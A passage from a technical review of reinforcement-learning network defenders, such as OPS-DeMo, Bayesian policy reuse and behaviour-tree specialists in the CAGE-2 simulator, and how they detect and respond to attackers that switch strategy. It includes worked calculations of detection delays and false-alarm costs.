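d = α e_f + (1 − α) e_nf

The strictness α is a number between 0 and 1. A higher value puts the decay closer to the error expected from an opponent that hasn't switched, so the algorithm tolerates less deviation. At each step OPS-DeMo adds e and subtracts d, and it keeps the running error between zero and the threshold. If it starts at zero and never reaches either limit again, its average change per step is

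- −(1 − α)(e_nf − e_f) if the opponent follows the assumed strategy
- +α(e_nf − e_f) if the opponent acts uniformly at random

OPS-DeMo uses the CUSUM method from DEXTER+C with an upper limit added. It keeps a running error for every strategy in the library. When the assumed strategy's error reaches the threshold, OPS-DeMo raises an alarm and assumes the opponent is now using the strategy with the lowest running error. It halves that strategy's error to avoid immediately raising another alarm, and the agent switches to the matching specialist. OPS-DeMo processes each action as it arrives and doesn't need to store past ones.

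### A worked example

Take an opponent with four actions and an assumed strategy that chooses them with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The favourite action gives an error of 0.3, and each of the others gives 0.9. With α = 0.9, the quantities are

e_f = 0.7 × 0.3 + 3 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.48

e_nf = 3/4 = 0.75

d = 0.9 × 0.48 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.507

While the opponent keeps to the strategy, the running error tends to fall by 0.027 per step (0.48 − 0.507 = −0.027), but it cannot go below zero. If the opponent moves its 0.7 probability to a different action and gives the old favourite a probability of 0.1, the average error becomes 0.84. The running error then rises by an average of 0.333 per step (0.84 − 0.507) and reaches a threshold of 3 in about 9 steps.

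Before the switch, the running error tends to fall only slightly, since the opponent takes an unlikely action on 30% of steps and each one adds 0.393. A cluster of these actions can push the error to the threshold by chance. The table gives approximate figures for this example, treating the running error as a random walk.

| Strictness α | Threshold | Steps to detect the switch | Average steps to a false alarm |
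|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3 | 9.8 | 1,000 |
| 0.9 | 3 | 9.0 | 330 |
| 0.99 | 3 | 8.4 | 150 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 18.0 | 3,600 |

Raising α from 0.8 to 0.99 shortens the delay by little more than one step but makes false alarms more than six times as frequent. Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but makes false alarms about eleven times rarer. Mridul and colleagues tried four values of α from 0.8 to 0.99 and found that higher values identified the opponent's strategy correctly more often, although they mention the risk of false alarms. Their opponents may have been more predictable than the one in this example. A nearly deterministic opponent rarely takes an unlikely action, so a high α would cause fewer false alarms.

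The upper limit on the running error also matters. Without it, if the opponent followed one strategy for 100 steps, the other strategy's running error would grow to about 33. After a switch, that error would fall by only 0.027 per step and take more than 1,200 steps to return to zero. With the limit, it is 3 at the switch and slightly lower when the alarm comes. Halving it then leaves a margin of at least 1.5 before another alarm.

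This also limits the damage from a false alarm. If OPS-DeMo wrongly adopts the other strategy, that strategy's running error rises back to the threshold in about five steps, and the agent can return to the right specialist. But if the opponent's strategy isn't in the library, the running error for every stored strategy may keep reaching the threshold, so the agent changes specialist every few steps without finding one that fits. Mridul and colleagues leave detecting and learning unforeseen strategies to future work.

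### Switches that the running error misses

In the example, an opponent that switches from taking its favourite action 70% of the time to always taking it would never trigger an alarm. Each action gives an error of 0.3, which is below the decay of 0.507, so the running error stays at zero. The switch could still be harmful if the favourite action is an attack.

More generally, if the opponent takes the favourite action with probability q, the running error changes on average by

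0.9 − 0.6q − 0.507 = 0.393 − 0.6q

The detection statistic tends to rise only when q is below 0.655. Above that value, an alarm can still happen by chance, but the opponent can follow its new strategy for a long time without causing one.

The opponent can even switch without changing the errors. Suppose it still takes its favourite action with probability 0.7 but puts the remaining 0.3 on one action instead of splitting it evenly among three. If that action is disrupting a server, disruption becomes three times as frequent, but the running error behaves as before because all three unlikely actions give the same error. Kazari and colleagues' second running total, which is meant to detect behaviour that is too predictable, would catch an opponent that always takes the favourite but miss this one, because their score also depends only on how likely each action was.

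If the new strategy were in the library, a defender could detect both changes by comparing the probabilities of the actions under the two strategies, which is the basis of optimal sequential tests. An opponent that always takes its favourite action is 1/0.7 = 1.43 times as likely to take it as one that does so 70% of the time. After 13 such actions, the likelihood ratio is about 100 to 1 in favour of the new strategy. OPS-DeMo has the probabilities this comparison needs but considers another strategy only after the assumed one has reached the threshold.

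OPS-DeMo also detects switches slowly when the assumed strategy is close to uniform. Both average changes depend on e_nf − e_f, which shrinks to zero as the probabilities become equal. With probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, that difference is 0.03 instead of 0.27. If the opponent began to play uniformly, reaching the threshold would then take about 111 steps, compared with 12 in the original example. The paper acknowledges this weakness and also leaves it to future work.

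### A test with a partner in place of an opponent

Mridul and colleagues tested OPS-DeMo on a 10 × 10 grid where two predators hunt two prey. Predator B chases either Prey X or Prey Y and changes target every 100 steps. The learning agent, Predator A, can see Predator B's actions but receives no signal when the target changes. Predator A gets 100 points if the pair catches both prey, and it loses a point for each step without prey next to it and for each collision. An episode lasts at most 40 steps.

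Over 25 runs of 1,000 episodes, OPS-DeMo earned a mean reward of 89.97 per episode. A single PPO policy trained with a Predator B that switched targets earned 60.14. The PPO policy's rewards varied much more, with a standard deviation of 53.0, compared with 18.8 for OPS-DeMo. Most of the difference in mean reward seems to come from failed episodes. If each episode earned either about 93 points for success or about −25 for failure, the reported figures would imply that plain PPO failed in roughly 28% of episodes and OPS-DeMo in 3%.

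The PPO policy chose its actions from the current state alone, whereas OPS-DeMo used Predator B's earlier actions. The test therefore shows that this history is useful, but not that a running error is the best way to use it. A PPO policy with memory would have been a fairer comparison. The researchers left out SAM because of its undefined decay and Bayesian policy reuse because it relies on rewards from complete episodes.

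The test has more basic limits for a network defender. The "opponent" is a partner with the same goal and has no reason to hide a switch. It has only two strategies, both in the library, so the algorithm never has to recognise an unknown one. It switches every 100 steps, but an episode lasts at most 40, so most episodes contain no switch. Successful episodes lose only about 7 points to penalties, so they are probably much shorter than 40 steps, and switches within them are even rarer. The result is therefore mainly evidence about an opponent that changes between episodes.

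### Inferring actions the defender cannot see

These methods, like many others, all need to see the other agent's behaviour. *Dealing with Non-Stationarity in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares 18 methods for coping with changing agents. The eight that model their opponents all use the opponents' observations, actions or internal parameters at some stage. The survey calls it "too strong" to assume access to an opponent's observations and actions during testing, and lists working without that access as an open problem.

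A possible solution is to infer the hidden actions from their effects. Samaddar, Neema and colleagues (2026) do this in CAGE-2 in *Learning Red Agent Policy from Observations for Neurosymbolic Autonomous Cyber Agents*. Their system takes two successive 52-bit observations and the defender's action between them, and estimates what the attacker did in that step. The paper calls this a prediction, although the attacker has already acted.

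In the first of three training stages, one neural network compresses the earlier and later observations and the defender's action into a short list of numbers, called a latent action. A second network is trained to reconstruct the later observation from the earlier one, the defender's action and the latent action. Since the defender's action is already an input, the latent action has to encode whatever else changed, including the attacker's effect. The best length was 18 numbers for B_line and 29 for Meander, whose behaviour is more varied.

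In the second stage, another network learns to reproduce these latent actions. In the third, a final network translates each one into a type of attack, a subnet and a target machine. The system has separate networks for Meander and B_line. Samaddar and colleagues trained each set on 10,000 transitions, a hundredth as many as in their earlier transition monitor's record.

They then tested both sets on new episodes and tested the system against RedSwitch without further training. Each test covered 100 episodes of 100 steps.

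| Result | B_line | Meander | RedSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's action correct at subnet level | 99.82% | 97.49% | 95.85% |
| Attacker's action correct at host level | 95.28% | 77.71% | 83.83% |
| Reconstructed observation wrong in one bit | 0.02% | 4.48% | 2.28% |
| Reconstructed observation wrong in two or more bits | 0.04% | 0.52% | 2.67% |

Against Meander, which makes random choices, the system usually identifies the right subnet but is less reliable at identifying the machine. The paper doesn't compare these scores with guesses based only on the attacker's usual behavior. Such guesses might do quite well against B_line's fixed route, so the 95.28% score doesn't show how much the system learned from the observations.

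Under RedSwitch, accuracy on the target machine falls between the figures for Meander alone and B_line alone, and Samaddar and colleagues attribute the improvement over Meander to the B_line part of each episode. But RedSwitch switches at step 20 on average, so it uses B_line for about 80 steps of a 100-step episode. If switching did not reduce accuracy, the weighted average would be about 92%, well above the 83.83% measured in the test. The subnet score is lower than against either strategy alone.

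The shortfall could come from two problems, which the paper doesn't separate. After the switch, the defended network passes through states that neither training set contains, and the system may keep using the neural networks trained for Meander until the defender recognises B_line.

The reconstruction errors suggest that unfamiliar states are at least part of the explanation. About 5% of reconstructed observations contain an error under both Meander and RedSwitch, but more than half of the errors under RedSwitch involve two or more bits, compared with only a tenth under Meander. A monitor that counted only whether each reconstruction was right or wrong would not distinguish the two attackers.

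Large reconstruction errors could therefore signal a switch, but even under RedSwitch they occur on fewer than 3 steps in 100. If they were spread evenly over the 80 steps after the switch, the first would appear after about 30 steps. They would be much more useful if most came right after the switch, but the paper doesn't report when they happened.

Training also requires a record of the attacker's actions. Samaddar and colleagues modified the simulator to supply these labels, which no defender would have during an attack. The first two stages don't need labels, so in principle a defender could train them on ordinary network records and use a small labelled set for the third. The researchers didn't test this, because they labelled the same transitions they used for the first two stages. On a real network, labels could come from a staged attack, but they would cover only the strategies the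 testers thought to use.

The inferred actions help show where a defence is weak. In the same set of tests, attackers had privileged access for 82 of 10,000 steps under Meander, 903 under B_line and 724 under RedSwitch. Many of the inferred actions during those steps targeted User 3 and Enterprise 0, so an operator could first examine how the defender handles those two machines. The RedSwitch figure is close to the 739 expected from a mixture of 20 Meander steps for every 80 B_line steps. By this rough measure, the switch itself did little additional harm to the defender, which had a specialist for each strategy.

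### Using inferred actions to detect a switch

In Samaddar and colleagues' system, the defender first decides which strategy it faces and then selects the matching set of networks. The system does not itself detect switches. If the defender still classifies the attacker's strategy as Meander, it uses networks trained only on Meander's moves. These may treat an ambiguous change as a Meander move and so hide the evidence of a switch.

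The system infers the attacker's action from the two observations and the defender's action, which the transition monitor also looks up in its record, so the inferred action also adds no new evidence about the current step. However, the monitor treats all transitions missing from its record alike, while an inferred action could show that an unfamiliar transition was an exploit against a server. A method such as OPS-DeMo could then compare that exploit with the known strategies.

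OPS-DeMo would have to allow for mistakes in the inferred actions. The earlier strategy chooses among four actions with probabilities 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. If the defender infers the right action 80% of the time, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three, it infers the most likely action on only 58% of steps, and the average error rises from 0.48 to 0.552. This exceeds the decay of 0.507, so the running error grows by 0.045 per step and reaches the threshold in about 67 steps even if the opponent never switches.

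The remedy is to compare the inferred actions with the expected probability of inferring each one, here 0.58, 0.14, 0.14 and 0.14. The running error then falls slightly while the opponent keeps to its strategy and rises by about 0.179 per step after the switch. Detection takes about 17 steps instead of 9. This correction requires knowing how often the defender misidentifies each action, and those rates can change with the switch. Samaddar and colleagues' system, for example, made more mistakes about the attacker's subnet under RedSwitch than under either strategy it had trained on.

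## Identifying the new strategy and changing the defence

After a transition monitor raises an alarm, the defender still has to identify the attacker's new strategy and decide how to respond. OPS-DeMo switches to the specialist for the stored strategy that best fits the attacker's recent actions. A CAGE-2 defender cannot see the attacker's actions, so it needs another way to choose a policy from its library.

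### Two specialists and a rule for choosing

In *Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning*, Foley, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a small library of PPO specialists for CAGE-2, one against Meander and two against B_line. One B_line specialist received the usual 52 bits plus a bit for whether its last action had worked. The other received the same information condensed into 27 numbers. The table gives average points lost over 1,000 episodes of 100 steps, with standard deviations in brackets.

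| Specialist | Lost to B_line | Lost to Meander |
|---|---|---|
| Meander | 24.9 (9.2) | 17.7 (5.1) |
| B_line, 53 bits | 14.4 (30.3) | 145.3 (123.9) |
| B_line, 27 numbers | 13.0 (6.2) | 269.6 (235.2) |

Choosing the wrong specialist is much worse against Meander than against B_line. Against B_line, the Meander specialist loses about 12 points more than the better B_line specialist, but against Meander, that B_line specialist loses about 252 points more than the Meander specialist. Foley and colleagues suggest that Meander's wide exploration forces its defender to learn a more general policy. But the Meander specialist on MiniCAGE did badly against B_line, so the asymmetry may come from these particular policies rather than from the attackers.

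To choose between the specialists, Foley and colleagues studied the attackers' opening moves. Their defender checks once, at step 4, whether the attacker has scanned two different hosts. If so, it classifies the attacker as Meander, and otherwise it assumes B_line or no attack. This rule was correct in all 1,000 test episodes, as was a learned controller that kept a running score for each possible answer to each sequence of four observations.

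An older PPO controller, which chose again at every step, picked the right specialist only 30.3% of the time against B_line and 42.9% against Meander. Surprisingly, these errors did little damage. With the Meander specialist and the 27-number B_line specialist, the defender lost 13.1 points to B_line and 21.2 to Meander under the PPO controller, compared with 13.0 and 17.6 under the learned controller that was always right. The paper doesn't show whether the PPO controller chose well at the steps that mattered or whether a wrong choice does little harm when it lasts only a few steps.

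A rule that identifies the attacker from its opening moves can't detect a mid-episode switch, so the defender would keep treating the attacker as Meander after RedSwitch changes to B_line.

### Bayesian policy reuse

*Bayesian Policy Reuse* (Rosman, Hawasly and Ramamoorthy, 2015) proposed a more general way to choose a policy for tasks that end before an agent could learn one from scratch. In one example, a base station sends drones to look for poachers in a wildlife reserve. The poachers' tactics vary, and the station can send only a few drones before the poachers leave.

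Before deployment, the agent tries every policy in its library on every known task and records how the results vary. For a defender, each task is an attacker strategy τ. During deployment, the agent keeps a belief β(τ), the probability that it is facing τ. After it uses policy π and receives evidence σ, it updates the belief by Bayes' rule:

βₜ(τ) = P(σₜ | τ, πₜ) βₜ₋₁(τ) / Σ_τ′ P(σₜ | τ′, πₜ) βₜ₋₁(τ′)

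The evidence can be anything the agent observes that correlates with how well its policy performs. The simplest choice is the score for the whole episode.

Take a defender that runs Foley and colleagues' Meander specialist and gives Meander a probability of 0.9 and B_line 0.1. It then loses 30 points in one episode. If losses follow bell curves with the means and standard deviations in the table, a loss of 30 has a probability density of 0.0041 under Meander and 0.0372 under B_line. The new belief in B_line is

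(0.0372 × 0.1) / (0.0372 × 0.1 + 0.0041 × 0.9) ≈ 0.50

One bad episode raises the belief from 10% to 50%. A second episode with the same loss raises it to 90%, and a third to 99%.

Whether the defender should change specialist depends on what each mistake costs as well as on the belief. If b is the belief in B_line, the expected losses are

Meander specialist: 24.9b + 17.7(1 − b)

B_line specialist (27 numbers): 13.0b + 269.6(1 − b)

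The B_line specialist is the better choice only when b is above about 0.95, so this defender should wait for the third bad episode. The same calculation gives a threshold of 0.42 for the two MiniCAGE specialists, so a single fixed confidence level would not suit both libraries. Rosman and colleagues also consider selection rules that sometimes try a different policy to learn more about the task.

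A library doesn't need an entry for every possible attacker. Rosman and colleagues treat two tasks as the same type if every policy in the library has scores on the two that differ by no more than ε. With ε = 10 and only the Meander specialist in the library, Meander and B_line would be one type, because that specialist's average losses to them differ by 7.2 points. Adding either B_line specialist would make them separate types.

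### Evidence that arrives once per episode

The original method assumes that the task stays the same from one episode to the next. *Identifying and Tracking Switching, Non-Stationary Opponents* (Hernandez-Leal, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) introduces BPR+, which extends the method to opponents that switch strategies, and tests it on the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

The simplest change in BPR+ is to add a small amount to every belief to keep it above zero, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability that has reached zero. This floor also speeds up recovery from very low beliefs. Suppose two strategies start at even odds, and the evidence favours the old one by 2 to 1 in each of 19 rounds. The odds against the new strategy are then about 524,000 to 1. If the opponent now switches, and each round favours the new strategy by 3 to 1, the belief takes 12 rounds to return to even odds, or 5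 with a floor of 1%. A higher floor would shorten this further, but a few misleading rounds could then more easily cause a false identification.

Zheng, Meng and colleagues (2018), in *A Deep Bayesian Policy Reuse Approach Against Non-Stationary Agents*, adapted BPR+ to neural networks and games with visual input. They also found that scores alone can be too ambiguous. Consider a cooperative game in which the players score zero whenever their policies don't match. A zero rules out the one partner strategy that would have matched, but leaves all the others as likely as before relative to each other. Deep BPR+ therefore also models the other agent's actions during the episode and compares them with its stored models. It multiplies the two kinds of evidence:

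new β(τ) ∝ p(τ) P(u | τ, π) β(τ)

Here u is the episode's score, and p(τ) is higher when the observed behaviour is closer to strategy τ. Zheng and colleagues treat the score and the behaviour as independent, but in many games the score depends partly on the other agent's actions, so the product may include some evidence twice and make the belief overconfident.

Tests of Deep BPR+ and BPR+ used three grid games, including a small version of soccer, in which the other agent had five or six strategies and switched every few episodes. Deep BPR+ identified the strategy more accurately than BPR+, whose accuracy fell sharply when switches became more frequent. After a wrong identification, BPR+ had to try its policies one by one, and the other agent could switch again before it found the right one.

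Deep BPR+ still changes policy only at the start of an episode, because its score arrives at the end of one, and this is too slow for a mid-episode switch. If RedSwitch changes to B_line at step 20 of 100, the defender gets no score until the episode ends, after the losses have happened. That score comes from 20 steps of Meander and 80 of B_line, so it may match neither stored distribution. Even if the defender correctly concludes that the episode ended with B_line, it would start the next episode with the B_line specialist, when RedSwitch is using Meander again.

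Zheng and colleagues point out that the agent could update its belief at every step if it used the immediate reward as evidence. In CAGE-2, that reward would usually be weak evidence, because a specialist that loses 13 to 18 points over 100 steps loses less than 0.2 points per step on average, whichever attacker it faces. The reward also depends on which machines the attacker holds, and a real defender cannot observe that, although a simulator can calculate it.

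### Updating the belief at every step

The 52-bit observation arrives at every step and doesn't have this problem. Le and Stadler's defender, BF-PPO, already uses it in a particle filter to update a belief about the network. The defender then draws one state at random from the filter's current set and gives that state to a PPO policy, which picks the action.

In 100-step episodes, Le and Stadler's BF-PPO defender lost an average of 12.8 points to B_line and 11.6 to Meander, compared with 13.8 and 16.6 for CardiffUni's defender on the leaderboard. This comparison gives BF-PPO an advantage, because Le and Stadler trained it separately for each attacker, while CardiffUni's defender had to work out which one it faced. But BF-PPO also did better throughout training when they trained CardiffUni's method separately for each attacker.

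Le and Stadler didn't test an attacker that switches strategy. The defender could track a switch by giving each simulated state in the filter a label for the attacker's strategy and letting the label change with a small probability at each step. The share of states with a given label would then be the defender's estimate of the probability that the attacker is using that strategy.

For example, suppose 950 of 1,000 states carry the label Meander and 50 carry B_line. The defender receives an observation that is reproduced in 2% of simulations from Meander states and 40% of simulations from B_line states. Running one simulation from each state would give 19 matches for Meander and 20 for B_line, so the belief in B_line would rise from 5% to 51% in one step. The small chance of a label change would serve the same purpose as the floor in BPR+, by ensuring that some B_line states are always available.

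The main obstacle is computing time. Fewer than 4% of the simulations in this example match the observation, so the filter would need about 26,000 simulated steps to collect its next 1,000 states. Samaddar and colleagues recorded a million steps in the CAGE-2 simulator in 27 hours. At that speed, one step of the defence would take about 40 minutes. A faster simulator such as MiniCAGE would help. An unlisted strategy creates a worse problem. Le and Stadler's procedure keeps drawing until it has enough matches, so it would never finish if no simulation could reproduce the observation. A practical version would need a limit on the number of draws, and reaching that limit could serve as an alarm.

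### A behaviour tree that changes specialist

Potteiger and colleagues' defender uses a neural network to label the attacker's strategy directly from recent observations, rather than keeping an explicit belief about it. This takes far less computation during an episode.

The defender is a behaviour tree, a structure that game and robot developers use to organise small routines. At every step, the program works through the tree from the root. A sequence node runs its branches in order and succeeds only if all of them do, while a fallback node tries its branches until one succeeds. In this tree, the first branch checks whether the attacker's strategy has changed and selects a different specialist if it has. The later branches let the current specialist choose whether to inspect a machine, clean one up or place a decoy, and then carry out the choice.

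A genetic algorithm designed the tree's layout by breeding and testing candidates in a simplified game where a firefighter tries to contain a fire on a network. The best candidate scored the same as a tree an expert built by hand. The tree makes the defender easier to inspect because an operator can see when the defender switches specialists.

The library contains two PPO specialists, one for Meander and one for B_line. Each has one hidden layer of 64 units and was trained for 1,000 episodes, or 100,000 steps. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), a type of recurrent network, checks for a switch. It reads the last five observations and outputs either Meander or B_line. Potteiger and colleagues trained it on another 100,000 observations, which an oracle with direct access to the simulator had labelled with the attacker's true strategy.

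Three defenders then each played 1,000 episodes against RedSwitch. All three scanned the network for the first three steps to identify the initial strategy.

| How the defender identifies the strategy | Average score against RedSwitch |
|---|---|
| Once, at the start (CardiffUni's method) | −32.03 |
| LSTM, throughout the episode | −19.56 |
| Oracle that reports the exact step of the switch | −17.84 |

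The oracle improves the score by 14.19 points over identifying the attacker once, and the LSTM improves it by 12.47, or about 88% as much. The remaining gap of 1.72 points is small, about what a defender would lose if the attacker held and disrupted the operational server for one extra step every six or seven episodes. Potteiger and colleagues also saw no noticeable drop in performance during the steps when the attacker could switch.

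The gain seems to come from continuing to check the attacker's strategy after the opening steps, rather than from the behaviour tree itself. Against attackers that never switched, the tree did slightly worse than CardiffUni's original defender.

The results show less clearly how well the LSTM recognises B_line. RedSwitch always switches exactly once, from Meander to B_line, and never after step 30. A defender that ignored its observations and changed to the B_line specialist at step 30 would therefore have the right specialist for the rest of every episode. This defender would have been a useful baseline, because the results don't show how much better the LSTM is than switching at a fixed step.

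The LSTM may also have learned a shortcut from its labels. If the training episodes came from RedSwitch, about 80% of their steps were labelled B_line, including every step after step 30. The LSTM could then do well by treating any advanced attack as B_line. This would work against RedSwitch but cause false switches against an attacker that kept using Meander and reached the servers. Potteiger and colleagues tested against attackers that never changed strategy, but without the defender's switching mechanism, so those tests don't rule this out.

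A switch in the opposite direction could be more damaging if the defender missed it, because a B_line specialist would then be facing Meander. In Foley and colleagues' tests, the defender lost 145 to 270 points in that matchup. An attacker could have reason to switch this way, for instance to resume exploring when the defender blocks the direct route.

### Restoring a machine before changing policy

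A defender could score higher than the oracle. The oracle changes specialist at the right moment, but the B_line specialist then takes over a network that Meander has already attacked. Samaddar and colleagues tested whether the defender should first undo some of that damage.

They added their transition monitor and a new branch to the same behaviour tree. When the monitor raised an alarm, the defender used this branch to restore the affected machine in the same step, then switched to the B_line specialist in the next step.

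Samaddar and colleagues then compared this defender with one that changed specialist without restoring anything, across 1,000 episodes of 100 steps each. Without the Restore, the network kept entering states absent from the B_line record and the alarms continued, even though the defender was running the right specialist. With the Restore, each episode contained zero to two unfamiliar transitions. RedSwitch should switch in every episode, so the monitor presumably failed to detect the switch in episodes with none.

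The five-machine network from earlier shows when and why restoring can help. A switch after U2 leads to the inherited state {U1, U2, E}. Restoring U2 leaves U1 and E, which the direct attacker's specialist has seen in training, but restoring E leaves U1 and U2, which it hasn't seen. A single Restore therefore brings the network back to a familiar state only if the old strategy left one out-of-place machine and the defender chooses that machine.

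This may often have been true in CAGE-2, because Meander had privileged access on fewer than 1% of steps in Samaddar and colleagues' later tests. A weaker defender might have to restore several machines, at one step each, while the new attack continued.

The count of unfamiliar transitions shows that the specialist returned to states like those in its record. The experiment doesn't report scores for the two versions, so we can't tell how many points this saved.

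### What restoring and false switches cost

Each Restore in CAGE-2 carries a one-point penalty and uses the defender's turn. In Le and Stadler's model of the simulator, Restore also removes every decoy on the machine, so the defender may need more turns to replace them. Counting only penalties, restoring an enterprise server makes up for the one-point penalty after one step, while restoring a user machine takes ten steps to do so unless it also keeps the attacker away from the servers.

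Samaddar and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate of 1.5% of episodes against Meander. At that rate, unnecessary Restores would lower the defender's score by only about 0.015 points per episode. They might matter more to a real organisation, because resetting an employee's computer can destroy work, and resetting the operational server would interrupt the factory, which is what the attacker wants.

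Changing specialist after a false alarm can lose the defender far more points than restoring a machine. If every alarm made the defender change permanently to Foley and colleagues' 27-number B_line specialist, each false alarm could lose up to 252 points when the attacker was still Meander. At a false-alarm rate of 1.5%, that averages 3.8 points per episode. A correct change would save about 12 points, so the gains would match the losses only if about a quarter of all episodes contained a switch. This estimate is rough because it applies scores from whole episodes to changes that happen partway through one.

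Making the change of defence reversible reduces the harm from a wrong switch. In Samaddar and colleagues' tree, an alarm triggers only the Restore, while a separate branch selects the specialist and can select a different one at the next step. The PPO controller in Foley and colleagues' tests was wrong more often than right and still scored well, which suggests that brief mistakes do limited harm.

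### Strategies that are not in the library

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the strategies on the list, so a defender using it can confidently mistake an unlisted strategy for a listed one. If an observation has a probability of 0.0001 under Meander and 0.00001 under B_line, a defender that began with even odds becomes 91% sure that the attacker is using Meander. But the observation is so improbable under both strategies that the attacker may well be using neither.

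BPR+ guards against this by checking how well each known strategy fits the evidence in absolute terms. For each known strategy, it averages the probability of its rewards over the last n rounds. If every average is below a threshold, it treats the opponent's strategy as new. The threshold is hard to set when the stored distributions differ in width. Under the bell curves from the earlier example, the density of the Meander specialist's losses to B_line never exceeds 0.043 because the losses vary so much. With a threshold of 0.05, even a typical series of B_line episodes would count as a new strategy.

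Once BPR+ detects a new strategy, it explores to learn a model and a best policy, much as MDP-CL does. It then simulates the old policies against the new opponent and the new policy against the old opponents, so that it can recognise all of these opponents later. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues assume that the opponent doesn't switch again during the learning phase.

Zheng and colleagues make the same assumption but shorten the learning. They combine all the specialists into one network that shares the image-processing layers but has separate output layers for each specialist. A new specialist starts with the shared layers and fresh output layers. In their tests, this was faster than learning from scratch and more reliable than starting from one existing specialist, which often led the agent to keep exploring in the wrong direction.

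A CAGE-2 defender could not train a specialist this way during an attack. Potteiger and colleagues' specialists needed 100,000 steps each, and Foley and colleagues trained theirs for 10 million, but fewer than 100 steps remain after RedSwitch changes strategy. Training would have to wait until after the incident, so the specialist would help only against later attacks of this kind. Analysts could write a script that imitates the new attacker and run it in a simulator. At the recording speed given above, 100,000 steps would take under three hours and 10 million about eleven days.

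Until then, the defender needs a policy that is tolerable against any attacker it might face. A cautious choice is the policy with the smallest worst-case loss. In Foley and colleagues' results, this is the Meander specialist, which loses 25 points on average in its worse case, compared with 145 and 270 for the B_line specialists. However, the defender gives up about 12 points by using it when the attacker turns out to be B_line. The 95% threshold from earlier balances caution against this loss by keeping the defender on the safer policy until it is sure enough to change.

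This calculation covers only the attackers in the table. A policy that is safe against Meander and B_line could still fail against a third attacker, as both CAGE 4 defenders did against Rice and colleagues' variant. Rosman and colleagues' measure of success, "library regret", has the same limitation because it is the gap between the policy the agent chose and the best one in its library. If every policy in the library fails against a new attacker, the agent can have zero library regret and still lose the network.

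The remaining option is to hand over to a human expert. Samaddar and colleagues argue that a trustworthy defender should do this when it can't handle a situation, but the defender they built uses the Restore action instead. When they tested it with B_line as an unknown strategy, it could keep restoring machines but had no suitable specialist to switch to, and alarms were much more frequent than after the attacker switched to a known strategy.

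The difference suggests that a defender could hand over to a person at the third alarm in an episode. A third alarm would be rare if the defender's library contained the right specialist and the defender restored the machine first. Samaddar and colleagues didn't test this rule, and the right number of alarms would depend on the network and the length of the episode.

A person also takes time to respond. If one CAGE-2 step represented a minute and an analyst took 15 minutes to start work, the defender would act alone for 15 steps. It would lose 165 points if the attacker disrupted the operational server throughout that time. The defender would need its cautious policy while it waited, and if the attacker already held an enterprise server, it might do better to call the analyst at the first alarm.

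## Training one policy to cope with many attackers

A policy library only helps if it covers the attacker's new strategy and the defender recognises that strategy in time. The alternative is to train a single policy on so many attackers, and so many switches between them, that a switch is familiar. The defender then needs no separate mechanism for detecting the switch or choosing a specialist policy, but its training episodes have to include the situations that a switch produces.

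### What the training episodes contain

The usual method is mixture training, which draws one attacker at the start of each training episode and keeps it to the end. Suppose strategy 1 comes up with probability w and strategy 2 otherwise. If episodes are equally long, a given defender spends this share of its training in state s:

d(s) = w d₁(s) + (1 − w) d₂(s)

Here d₁(s) and d₂(s) are the shares in episodes against each strategy alone. If neither strategy alone leads to a state, both terms are zero for any w. The inherited state {U1, U2, E} in the five-machine network is one such state.

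An attacker that switches within training episodes does produce that state. If the attacker starts every episode with the sweep and changes to the direct route after U1, U2 or U3 with equal probability, a third of the episodes pass through {U1, U2, E}. The defender can therefore learn by trial and error how to respond in that state.

Training one policy for many attackers is difficult because attackers can switch strategies in so many ways. Five strategies form 20 ordered pairs, and a 100-step episode has 99 points between steps, so there are 1,980 possible single switches. With two switches per episode, there are 388,080 combinations. A policy doesn't need to practise them all, because a switch at step 40 leaves the network in much the same state as one at step 41. But the trainer still has to guess which strategies an attacker might combine and how often it might switch.

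Potteiger and colleagues' RedSwitch test did not include a single policy trained against many attackers, since all three of their defenders chose between specialists. Two recent studies of single policies for network security kept the same attacker throughout each game, so they show what training against a mixture of attackers can do when the attacker doesn't switch mid-game.

### Self-play against two kinds of attacker

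In self-play, the attacker and defender learn at the same time by playing each other, so the defender meets many versions of an attacker instead of one that follows a fixed script. *Towards Attacker Type Agnostic Cyber Defense Agents* (Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis, 2025) uses this method in an extended version of YAWNING-TITAN, a simulator that represents a network as a graph of machines.

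The two attackers have the same five actions but different goals. The ransomware attacker tries to control at least 80% of the network. The other tries to get the data on one high-value machine, and is modelled on an advanced persistent threat (APT), a stealthy intruder with a long-term goal. The defender detects 60% of the attacker's activity and mistakes harmless activity for an attack 10% of the time. It earns 5,000 points for eliminating the attacker and loses points for each action it takes.

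Galinkin and colleagues trained one specialist defender against each of two attackers, and two more defenders against both. The "alternating" defender is a single PPO policy that faced a randomly chosen attacker in each of 3,500 training rounds. The "hierarchical" defender also faced randomly chosen attackers, but it has two lower-level policies and a manager that chooses between them at fixed intervals.

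On test networks of 50 machines, the hierarchical defender won 17.6% of its games, averaged over the two attackers, and the alternating defender won 17.25%, a difference of about one game in 300. Both did better on average than the specialists, although the APT specialist had the highest mean reward against the APT attacker.

Galinkin and colleagues call the result a robust defender, which overstates its performance. The highest win rate in any pairing was 31%, for the alternating defender against ransomware, and no defender won more than 4.6% of games against the APT attacker. The researchers attribute the low win rates partly to the detection rates they assumed.

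The two ways of averaging the rewards also rank the defenders differently. The hierarchical defender has the best mean, 383.28, while the alternating defender has the best interquartile mean, −326.01 against −369.52. An interquartile mean leaves out the best and worst quarters of the games. Every win in this game scores higher than every loss, and the defenders won far fewer than a quarter of their games against the APT attacker. The interquartile mean for that attacker therefore includes only losses, so it measures how much reward a defender gets when it loses.

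Each attacker kept the same aim throughout a game, so this experiment did not test whether the hierarchical defender's manager could respond to a switch. In principle it could, because it chooses again during the game.

### Choosing which opponents to practise against

A trainer can also make some opponents appear more often than others. In *PoolFlip*, Cadet, Boboila and colleagues (2025) tried this in a version of FlipIt, a game in which two players compete to control a resource, such as a server, and neither is told when the other takes it. A player earns one point for every step it holds the resource. At each of 100 steps, it can do nothing, spend one point to check who is in control, or spend two points to take the resource.

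The training pool has five scripted opponents. One takes the resource every four steps, one acts in bursts, and one becomes more likely to act the longer it has waited. The other two check the resource and retake it after losing it, one promptly and one after a delay.

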